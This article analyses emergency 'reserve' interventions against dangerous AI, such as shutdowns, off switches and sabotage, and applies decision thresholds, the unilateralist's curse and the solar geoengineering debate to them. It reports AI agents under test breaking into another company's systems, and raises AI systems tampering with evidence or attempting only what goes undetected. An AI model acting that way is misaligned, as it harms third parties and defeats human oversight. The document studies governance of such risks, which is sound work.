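# Holding AI interventions in reserve for emergencies, and the risks of one actor using them alone

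## What it means to hold an AI intervention in reserve

A reserve intervention is a measure against dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) that someone prepares in advance but intends to use only in an emergency. Proposed measures include suspending a single company's model, switching off data centres, sabotaging a rival's project, cutting internet connections, and using one powerful AI system to stop the others. Most would do serious damage even if they worked, so their proponents would keep them for a crisis. Critics doubt that anyone could recognise the crisis in time, or that anyone should hold such powers.

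The proposals mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies now run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision and have access to code, accounts and the internet. The emergency that usually motivates a reserve is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

Researchers define loss of control differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, include any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Reframing AI Loss of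 Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

The choice of definition determines how often a "real" emergency occurs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, under test with reduced safeguards, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from. This was arguably a loss of control on the wide definition, but not on the narrow one, because one company's own defences were enough to end it. It may still count as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger.

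### Use it, hold it, or never build it

Anyone who thinks a measure with serious drawbacks might one day be necessary can use it now, prepare it and hold it in reserve, or leave it unbuilt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for the second option. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, which could be built without committing anyone to use it.

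Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt, though, and they ask for the switch because governments do not yet agree that a halt is necessary. So people may support a reserve because they think waiting is better, or because they want stronger action and a reserve is the most they can get. Barnett and Scher also concede that a global switch could serve authoritarian ends. They propose careful design and multilateral enforcement to guard against this, and a reader who doubts that these would be enough has a reason to prefer that nobody builds the switch.

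The measure also stays unbuilt by default. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which crisis capabilities a competent government could put together on the spot. Of the 13 they rated, all but one needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios called for 12 of the 13 at once. The exact count means little, because this was a small pilot and the team did its own rating. But the general finding that most capabilities need preparation is consistent with *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, in which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that tracking the world's AI chips will become harder if governments put it off.

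A government needs more than an off switch to hold a shutdown in reserve. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), someone must be able to see the dangerous activity, identify its source, and have the authority to act. That person must also be able to interrupt the relevant parts while keeping essential services running, with a fallback that does not depend on whatever is failing.

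Most of the measures are interventions on AI: a shutdown, an act of sabotage, or a pause (a temporary stop to the training, testing or release of models). People carry them out against machines, networks or companies, and the means can in principle go unused until needed. Interventions by AI, which use one system to stop others, are harder to hold in reserve. The system has to be strong enough for the job, which may mean keeping it ahead of everyone else's, and its operators have to keep it under control. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI designed to hunt down a rogue AI (one acting against its operators' will and outside their control) would probably have to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI.

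### Four questions to ask of every case

The cases in this field run from thought experiments to government orders, and the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Why hold the measure back, when one could use it now or never build it?
2. What is the trigger, the stated condition under which someone may use it?
3. Who may use it, and may they do so by unilateral action, without the consent of the others it affects?
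4. What does the expectation of its use do to choices that people make today?

Perez takes an escalator's emergency button as the simplest case of a stop. The second and third questions have easy answers here, since the hazard is visible and anyone present may press the button, but much can still go wrong. In February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the marked button, and he later died. Washington's transit authority once had a policy of not publicizing its buttons because it had the opposite worry, that pranksters would press them and riders would fall.

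Both questions are harder to answer for AI agents. According to Perez, the developer, the company deploying the system and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it. The firm that a stop would hurt holds most of the evidence that would justify one, and a capable system might tamper with that evidence. The authority for a stop can be disputed even when the stop succeeds, as it was when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Giving more people the power to stop a system does not solve the problem, because an action tends to happen too often when any one of several independent actors can take it (the unilateralist's curse).

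### Why wait

The first reason to hold an intervention in reserve is the harm it would cause. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 stays within a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or computing more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would use Class 2 only if the disempowerment of humanity were imminent. Even if an authority restored power after a mistaken shutdown, the deaths it caused would be permanent.

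The second reason is that waiting can bring information, and there is still a lot to learn. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-replication. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it does not mean that the risk is low. They recommend sustained investment in better evaluations and advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm, which is roughly the attitude behind preparing an intervention and holding it in reserve.

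But waiting is useful only if the information arrives while the intervention can still work, and it may not arrive. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues expect such assessments to lag behind the most capable models. They add that a realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be one that no responsible researcher could run. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, raises the possibility that a more capable system might attempt only what it expects nobody to detect, so a fall in the number of warning shots would not be reassuring. Barnett and Scher think humanity loses if the switch is pressed too late.

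### A threshold for acting

Weather forecasting offers a simple rule for decisions of this kind. The Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR sets out the costs behind it. Acting costs C whether or not the bad event comes. Not acting costs L if the event comes and nothing if it does not. When the event has probability p, inaction costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > C / L.

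Suppose p is the probability that an emergency is real, C is the harm that using a reserve intervention would cause, and L is the harm it would avert if the emergency is real. Using the intervention is worthwhile on average when p is greater than C/L. If it works only half the time, it averts half as much harm on average, so the threshold for p doubles.

In this invented example, using the intervention does 1 unit of harm and averts 20 in a real crisis, so the threshold for using it is a 5% chance of a crisis. One period in 1,000 holds a real crisis, and a detector catches 90% of crises but also goes off in 1% of quiet periods. Over 100,000 periods, the detector catches 90 of the 100 crises and goes off in 999 of the 99,900 quiet periods. About 8% of its 1,089 alarms are therefore real.

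The 8% chance that an alarm is real exceeds the 5% threshold for acting, so the holder should act on every alarm, even though about eleven uses in twelve will be false alarms, meaning there was no real emergency. Under this policy, losses total 1,289 units: 1,089 from using the intervention and 200 from the ten crises the detector misses. Never acting would lead to losses of 2,000 units. A string of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that the holder is reckless or the detector is broken.

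The result is fragile, however. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5% | Use |
| Detector goes off in 2% of quiet periods | 4.3% | 5% | Hold |
| One crisis in 2,000 periods | 4.3% | 5% | Hold |
| Use averts 10 units of harm | 8.3% | 10% | Hold |
| Use costs half a unit | 8.3% | 2.5% | Use |

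Two careful people could disagree about any of these inputs and so respond to the same alarm in opposite ways. A forum post, *When should the fire alarm go off*, points out that someone can follow such a rule rationally and still choose a bad threshold by misjudging the relative costs or the background probability. Nobody has a record of past AI crises from which to estimate either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before it warrants mandatory measures, and to tell when a model has passed that point even if everyone agreed on it.

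The rule works least well when L is human extinction, because C / L can then become so small that almost any alarm would justify almost any response. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown. Such a shutdown would itself be a catastrophe, and counting that in C removes part of the disagreement. The rest is about how far to trust a small probability that somebody has guessed. An actor who leaves the costs to others out of C will set the threshold too low, which is one reason to worry about unilateral action.

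The rule also assumes that the measure must be used now or never. Suppose that in the example a second check could establish for certain whether an alarm is real. Waiting for the check would avoid using the measure on false alarms, but in a real crisis the measure might no longer work by the time the answer came. If delay does no other harm, waiting is the better choice as long as that risk stays below about 58%. The faster an emergency moves, the stronger the case for acting on the first alarm instead of verifying it. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. Accidents that move too fast for human oversight call for automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like the halts that stock exchanges impose in a crash. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, officials would authorise each escalation and keep it in place until they had verified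 that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher admits that reaching high confidence that the threat is gone may take a long time.

### What a reserve does before anyone uses it

An intervention held in reserve may also affect everyday decisions by creating moral hazard, in which people take more risk because they expect a remedy to be available later. A developer who believes that somebody can always shut a system down has less reason to be careful about what it deploys. Direct evidence of this for AI is thin. The closest evidence in Perez's article is a study by the researcher Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on oversight that people cannot actually provide.

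A party that expects an intervention may also try to pre-empt it by acting first. A company that expects a shutdown order might rush its release, and a state that expects sabotage might strike its rival first.

Preparation also affects the decision to use the measure. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. In the rule, resilience lowers C and therefore the threshold. A lower threshold helps more if the main danger is hesitation than if it is false alarms.

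Finally, a reserve can become less effective if it is rarely used. Perez points out that people become less vigilant when they watch over a process that rarely needs them. Plans also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues describe a set of American disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s that kept shaping the list of government capabilities long after the threats had changed. Frequent use can also weaken a reserve, if people stop responding. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate to the forecasting rule, which is the probability that a warning leads to action. In the example above, if only half the alarms led to action, the average cost per alarm would rise from 1 unit to about 1.3, although the detector was as good as before.

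## Why independent actors act too often: the unilateralist's curse

The threshold rule describes a single holder deciding whether to respond to an alarm, but many reserve interventions may have more than one holder. Several companies and states might be able to sabotage a rival's project, or have a powerful AI disable the chips that other projects run on, and any one of them could do it without asking the rest. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that a group in this position will act too often even if every member is well-meaning. A revised version appeared in *Social Epistemology* as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

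"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a group in which each member estimates what an action would be worth to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, most members will probably see this and refrain. But it takes only one member who overestimates the action's value for it to happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member. In one of the paper's invented examples, nineteen nations decide against cooling the Earth with solar geoengineering and a twentieth does it anyway. A real example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

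Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder wins, so the winner is often the person who overestimated its value the most. Unlike bidders, who want a bargain for themselves, the members of Bostrom's group all want what is best for everyone.

### Working through the model

Suppose that N actors are each considering an action whose true value to everyone is V. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor moves if its estimate is above zero. Let V be −1, so that the action does harm. Let the errors be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then moves only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 0.16. The probability that at least one of the N actors moves is

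P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

One actor on its own makes the mistake 16% of the time. With five actors, at least one makes it 58% of the time, and with ten, at least one makes it 82% of the time. If the five voted and followed the majority, they would make the mistake only about 3% of the time.

The trouble in the model comes from how the group combines its judgements. Nobody is selfish or leans towards action, since each error is as likely to be too low as too high. But when anyone can act alone, the highest estimate decides, and it tends to move further above the truth as the group grows. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth in larger groups. Letting anyone act alone does almost no harm when the action is good. If V is +1, the chance that all five actors wrongly hold back is about 1 in 10,000.

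The effect gets worse when the actors know less. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors in their estimates raises the chance that at least one of five actors acts mistakenly from 58% to 84%. This matters for AI emergencies, where estimates will be rough.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because AI companies read much of the same research and may share wrong assumptions. If the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five acts falls from 58% to about 41%. If the errors are identical, the five behave like one actor and the chance is 16%. Correlation weakens the curse, but it makes voting less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five is wrong about 11% of the time instead of 3%.

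Fear of losing a race can also lead to harmful action. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all human cognitive work, where a failure would ruin both. Because each player suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, its size does not affect when they choose to deploy, and both deploy early to avoid coming second. These players could agree completely about the danger and still race, so pooling their estimates would not help. Tan instead proposes changing their payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and by sharing the winner's prize. Real AI developers may well face both this race and the unilateralist's curse.

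### A veto has its own curse

Requiring everyone's consent would remedy this but create the same problem in reverse. Suppose a needed shutdown is worth +1 and five authorities must all agree to it. If each wrongly objects 16% of the time, at least one of them blocks the shutdown 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling an initiative and count it as part of the unilateralist's curse because it differs only in sign.

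Bostrom and colleagues' main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would impede peace talks. National interest presumably explains many vetoes, but they think some may reflect a different estimate of the common good.

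A group can also choose a rule somewhere between these extremes. On the model's assumptions, five actors would make the following mistakes:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Needed action (+1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If a real emergency and a false alarm are equally likely, and missing the first is as bad as acting on the second, requiring three approvals is the best rule. If missing a real emergency would be much worse, two may be better. For a measure as destructive as shutting down the electricity supply, four or five might be right. The group also has to be fixed in advance, because someone who looks for two supporters among a hundred people, without counting the opponents, will almost always find them.

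States are unlikely to give up a veto over something as drastic as a global AI shutdown, but they may still be able to do better than strict unanimity. In *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared the usual unanimity rules with majority voting in which members also hold a veto. They found that the majority rule with a veto was better for some members and worse for none. This is probably because a member with mild doubts can vote against a proposal without blocking it, and can save the veto for serious objections.

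### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for anyone who is acting for the common good and could undertake or block something alone. That person should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias the curse would otherwise produce in the group. The principle still allows some unilateral action. The paper offers three ways to apply it, each suited to different circumstances.

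**Collective deliberation** means sharing data and reasoning before anyone decides. This works well when it is possible, but the actors may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. Sharing information can also be dangerous. For example, a company that discovers a new way for AI to do harm might spread the method by explaining why it is alarmed. Actors can also share everything they know and still disagree.

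Under **meta-rationality**, which the paper also lists as "epistemic deference", each actor corrects its own estimate. Experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Similarly, an actor can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In the paper's worked example, the values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should then act on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

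When the true value is −1, the higher bar cuts the chance that at least one of the four acts from 50% to about 9%. But when the true value is +1, it raises the chance that none of them acts from almost zero to 6%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, partly because real values seldom come as single numbers.

A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, extends the reasoning with a jury-voting result that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. Suppose several scientists each have a private impression of whether a risky paper would do good. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If all the others follow their own impressions, their silence means that they all think the paper is harmful, so a sensible scientist stays silent too. But the others can reason in the same way. If they would stay silent whatever they thought,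 the scientist learns nothing from their silence and must again rely on a private impression.

In the post's solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time. For 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who need to be at least 50% sure, the rate is about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression, and a good paper goes unpublished in about 18%. A majority vote would be wrong in only 2%. So perfectly rational actors greatly reduce the curse, but they still do much worse than actors who can confer.

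**Moral deference** lets people keep their own opinions while deferring to the group in their actions. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five actors decide, cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, although nobody's judgement has improved. Bostrom and colleagues prefer more acceptable rules, such as following existing laws and customs or a majority vote among those who could act. Where no vote is possible, each actor can go ahead only if it believes a majority would be in favour.

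A group can also agree to wait until it has a procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. National law helps less when an action affects other countries, because if every actor obeys its own government, the government with the most favourable view of the action decides for the whole world.

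It is also unclear who should have a vote. A country that thinks sabotaging AI projects is a bad idea may never develop the means to do it, so a vote among the countries that can carry out sabotage would leave out many opponents of sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and the argument that everyone affected by an action should have a say, but they do not settle either. They also mention an argument for excluding any actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

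### How people behave when one is enough

There is some evidence that people are subject to the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played economic games.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates one of the games on a computer. A reward is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes and is between 51% and 100% reliable. The group opens box A unless somebody chooses box B, in which case everyone gets box B. A player with a 60% reliable clue for B might reasonably choose it when playing alone, but in a large group would be wiser to leave the choice to someone with a better clue.

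Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an outcome when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also found that people sometimes declined to impose outcomes that looked desirable, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

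A few AI companies or governments deciding on a drastic measure would face similar conditions, so the curse may be weaker there than the simple model predicts. But fear of responsibility is an unreliable safeguard because it can also stop someone from doing what is needed, as with the riders who walked past the escalator button near Boston.

### Is the curse a bad thing?

The most awkward evidence against the principle comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called embarrassing for their argument. In the 2016 version, they drop Galileo but still concede that much recognised progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam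 War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not.

They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. People in the past may also have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky, since many separate acts of defiance could amount to one large bet on science that happened to turn out well. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle anyway. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse without also removing the deference could make things worse.

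*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay by David Hornbein (2020), argues that people are still too deferential. Anyone who wants to act alone has to overcome habits of conformity, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from lost funding to prison. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. Hornbein thinks that a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. In fields that need special caution, such as sharing weapons technology, he thinks the harms are already widely understood, and that people who want restraint should argue from specific harms.

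Hornbein's examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. These cases show how valuable independent judgement can be, but they are weak evidence for drastic action by one party. Semmelweis proposed a practice that others could test and abandon, and Petrov used his judgement to avoid setting off an irreversible response. Much of the favourable record of acting alone concerns ideas and disclosures, which are quite different from a state shutting down another country's power grid. Hornbein is right, however, that anyone who invokes the curse against a proposed intervention should still have to explain what specific harm it would do.

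Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks when it matters in practice. He points out that institutions often catch individuals' errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to detect such problems. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who are too optimistic about their own chances. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where society has not built these protections, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

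Armstrong's test also distinguishes between reserve interventions. A company that wrongly suspends its own model bears much of the loss itself and can restart the model later, so later judgement can correct the mistake, as in drug testing. A mistaken act of sabotage, however, may provoke retaliation before anyone has reviewed it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse persists in a milder form even for reversible actions, since people waste effort undoing them and may end up repeatedly reversing each other's decisions. For example, two authorities that disagreed about a data centre could keep switching it off and on again.

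### When only one actor sees an emergency

An official who thinks an emergency has begun but sees nobody else acting needs to know what the others have seen. In the earlier example, about 8% of the detector's alarms were real, which was just enough to justify acting. Suppose another authority watches the same systems with an equally good detector whose errors are independent. If only the official's detector goes off, the chance that the emergency is real drops to about 0.9%, and the official should hold back. If both detectors go off, the chance rises to 89%.

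If the other authority cannot see the systems, its silence is not evidence either way. This is likely to be common with AI, because the engineers at the company that runs a model may be the only people who see an emergency, simply because only they can look. If there is time, they should show the evidence to someone competent to check it, ideally someone with different assumptions and a different employer.

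Meanwhile the engineers can take steps that are within their authority and that others can reverse, such as suspending their own model. The case for acting alone is much weaker when a measure would damage other people's systems or could not be undone. If there is no time to consult anyone, the engineers can use Bostrom and colleagues' imagined vote as a rough test, asking whether most of the people entitled to a say would support the measure if they had seen the same evidence. The test is easy to abuse, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

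An official who alone opposes a shutdown should have the same doubt. If four colleagues have independently examined the same evidence and want to go ahead, the lone objector is probably mistaken, and a veto would put that mistake into effect.

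## Solar geoengineering, an earlier debate about an emergency reserve

The longest debate about an emergency reserve is in climate policy, where scientists and philosophers have argued since 2006 over whether to develop a way of cooling the Earth quickly and keep it for a crisis. Two of the main worries are that people would do less about emissions if they knew of it, and that one country would use it at the expense of the rest. Nobody has used it to cool the climate, but researchers have run experiments on both worries.

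Stratospheric aerosol injection is a form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft or balloons would carry sulphur into the stratosphere, several miles up, where it would form fine particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5 °C over the following year.

### Research now, deploy only in an emergency

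The atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen revived the idea of solar geoengineering in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006). He noted that particle pollution near the ground causes more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, but its sulphur also cools the planet, so cleaning the air would speed up warming. Sulphur particles last only about a week in the lower atmosphere but one to two years in the stratosphere, so putting a few per cent as much sulphur there would give similar cooling. Crutzen estimated that this would cost $25–50 billion a year.

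He thought that cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but called the hope of cutting them enough "a pious wish". He therefore wanted research to start with computer models and, if the results were good, move on to small tests in the atmosphere. He supported deployment only if it had proven net advantages, and in particular if the climate was warming rapidly. His examples were warming of more than 2 °C, or of more than 0.2 °C per decade. Cooling would begin within about half a year of deployment.

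Crutzen expected the preparation to take much longer. In *Should we flood air with sulphur*, a 2006 news report on BioEd Online, he estimated 20 years of intensive international research. The same report quotes a scientist named Schmidt, who warned that people who don't want to do anything about greenhouse gases seize on ideas like this. Crutzen had written that the possibility of aerosol injection should not justify inadequate climate policies. He did not propose a way to keep it from being used as a justification, or say who would decide on deployment.

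### Gardiner's critique of "arming the future"

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner examined the reasoning behind such proposals in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). He called it the "Arm the Future Argument". In outline:

1. Cutting emissions is the best response to climate change, but countries have made little progress and will probably go on failing.
2. Some decades from now, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
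3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
4. They can choose it only if serious research starts soon.
5. So serious research should start now.

The argument appeals even to people who dislike geoengineering, because its supporters accept that geoengineering is an evil. Gardiner replies that the argument assumes there will be an emergency. Even if people would prefer geoengineering to catastrophe, they may never face that choice, or may have other options. Research could also make the emergency more likely, if it encouraged governments to put off cutting emissions. Big projects also tend to acquire institutions that promote them, so research may be hard to separate from deployment.

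People who expect an emergency also have more options than people who are already in one. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without asking how it got there, but someone who expects children to fall in can build a wall around the pond. For climate change, Gardiner's equivalent of the wall is a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap. If the crisis came anyway, future people might be better off with a stockpile of solar panels or a strong programme for climate refugees than with geoengineering. Supporters of geoengineering research therefore have to show that it is better than these alternatives, not just better than doing nothing.

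Gardiner's most distinctive point is that the people who cause the crisis and the people who have to respond to it will probably belong to different generations, though supporters tend to write that "we" may have to choose the lesser evil. Someone who wrongly puts others in danger usually owes them more than a bad option for escaping it. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or have to run graver risks itself. It would owe even more if it let the crisis develop partly because it knew that others could fall back on geoengineering. This is a form of moral hazard in which one group takes the risk and another bears it. A generation that used geoengineering might also have to live with having harmed innocent people whom the catastrophe would have spared.

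Finally, Gardiner distrusts the argument because it is convenient for rich countries, which could pay for some research and keep emitting. He parodies it with an argument that follows the same steps and concludes that a family that fears climate chaos should start preparing to fight for survival, perhaps by taking the children out of school and training them for combat in the wilderness. He thinks this would evade responsibility while there is still time to prevent the chaos.

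Gardiner concludes that the case for research is far from straightforward, which is a weaker claim than that research is wrong. The present generation may owe its successors research even if it also owes them more. A supporter of research could accept most of his points and call for emission cuts, cheap clean energy and geoengineering research together. His critique is strongest if research would displace the other measures, which is an empirical question.

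In another version of the argument, the people who need help are less to blame. It holds that desperate nations would be justified in using geoengineering, and that developed nations ought to help by researching it. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, finds two interpretations of this argument inadequate. But the possible benefits to poor countries are large. Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, estimate that in a world 2.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, 1 °C of cooling would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year by 2080. Deaths would fall in many hot, poor regions and rise in some cold, rich ones. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.2 million more deaths a year to 2.7 million fewer.

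### Can anyone declare a climate emergency in time?

Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, argue that an emergency would not work as the trigger for solar geoengineering. Supporters often describe the emergency as a tipping point, at which part of the climate system shifts into a new state. Some parts, such as ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest, respond slowly to warming, so by the time anyone notices that they have tipped, it may be too late to save them. Warning signs are also unreliable when the climate is changing quickly. The evidence in 2015 suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet had already tipped during the previous 20 years, yet nobody had declared an emergency.

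Faster changes, such as an abrupt shift in a monsoon, look more like emergencies. But they are usually regional, and cooling the whole planet could make them worse. To decide how much to cool the planet, officials would also have to use the same climate models that had failed to predict the tipping point.

Sillmann and colleagues add that an emergency can be "declared" but not "discovered", because calling something an emergency involves values and interests as well as facts. Politicians could declare one for their own purposes, and a declaration can suspend the normal rules of government.

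One reply is to agree on a measurable trigger in advance, which makes it harder for a government to invent an emergency later. Crutzen's examples were temperatures and rates of warming, which nobody has to forecast. Some of the worst damage might still come before the threshold is reached. Choosing 2 °C over 1.5 °C or 3 °C is also a value judgement, but it can be political without being arbitrary, as when governments declare epidemics.

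Another reply is to act earlier. *Climate engineering reconsidered* notes that one could argue for deploying aerosols before any warning signs appear, since the warnings might come too late. But this would bring new dangers, and countries might not approve it. Joshua Horton, one of Sillmann's co-authors, called for a different approach in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (2015), because the evidence for climate emergencies in the form of tipping points is contested. Without the emergency framing, supporters of geoengineering would have to defend it as an ordinary policy rather than a reserve, with benefits such as those Harding and colleagues estimate.

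### Does knowing about the reserve make people do less?

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested for moral hazard in an online experiment in Germany (*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, 2016). All the participants read about climate change. One group read nothing else, a second also read about aerosol injection and its risks, and a third read extra material about future climate change, to check whether reading more made a difference by itself. Everyone then received €10, could spend any part of it on carbon offsets at €1 each, and kept the rest. Each offset paid to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 50 kg.

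If knowing about aerosol injection made people do less, the second group should have bought the fewest offsets, but it bought the most:

| What participants read | Number of people | Average offsets bought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change only | 243 | 4.00 |
| Also aerosol injection | 211 | 4.59 |
| Also future climate change | 204 | 4.22 |

These differences were not statistically significant. But after adjusting for attitudes, education and other factors, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about aerosol injection raised purchases by 0.77 offsets, a statistically significant increase.

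The experiment is better evidence against a large decrease in offsets than for an increase. Merk and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that the unadjusted difference between the first two groups is probably between −0.1 and +1.3 offsets. The increase is less certain because it depends on the adjustment, and participants answered the attitude questions after reading the texts, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, most of them for finishing in under 12 minutes.

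Merk and colleagues suggest that people bought more offsets because they saw aerosol injection as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely. This explanation is tentative, since people who had no objection to laboratory research on aerosol injection also bought more. They cite similar evidence from a survey experiment by Kahan and colleagues (2015), in which people who learned about climate engineering became slightly more concerned about climate change. In other surveys and focus groups, however, people feared that aerosol injection would become an excuse for carbon-intensive lifestyles.

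None of this shows how governments or companies would behave, and they have far more than €10 at stake. Merk and colleagues say that policymakers and interest groups might still do less mitigation. In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner prefers "mitigation deterrence" to "moral hazard" because the worry covers any way one measure crowds out another. A research programme could take money from clean energy, for example, without making anyone more careless. In AI, the behaviour of developers and officials matters most, and an experiment on individuals buying carbon offsets is only weak evidence of how they would act.

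### The free driver

Countries that cut emissions pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, points out that aerosol injection has the opposite problem. He cites a rough estimate that it would cost $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. The country that wants the most cooling could therefore impose it on everyone. Weitzman calls such a country a "free driver".

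Unlike the well-meaning actors in the unilateralist's curse, a free driver may judge its own interests correctly, so sharing information would not stop it.

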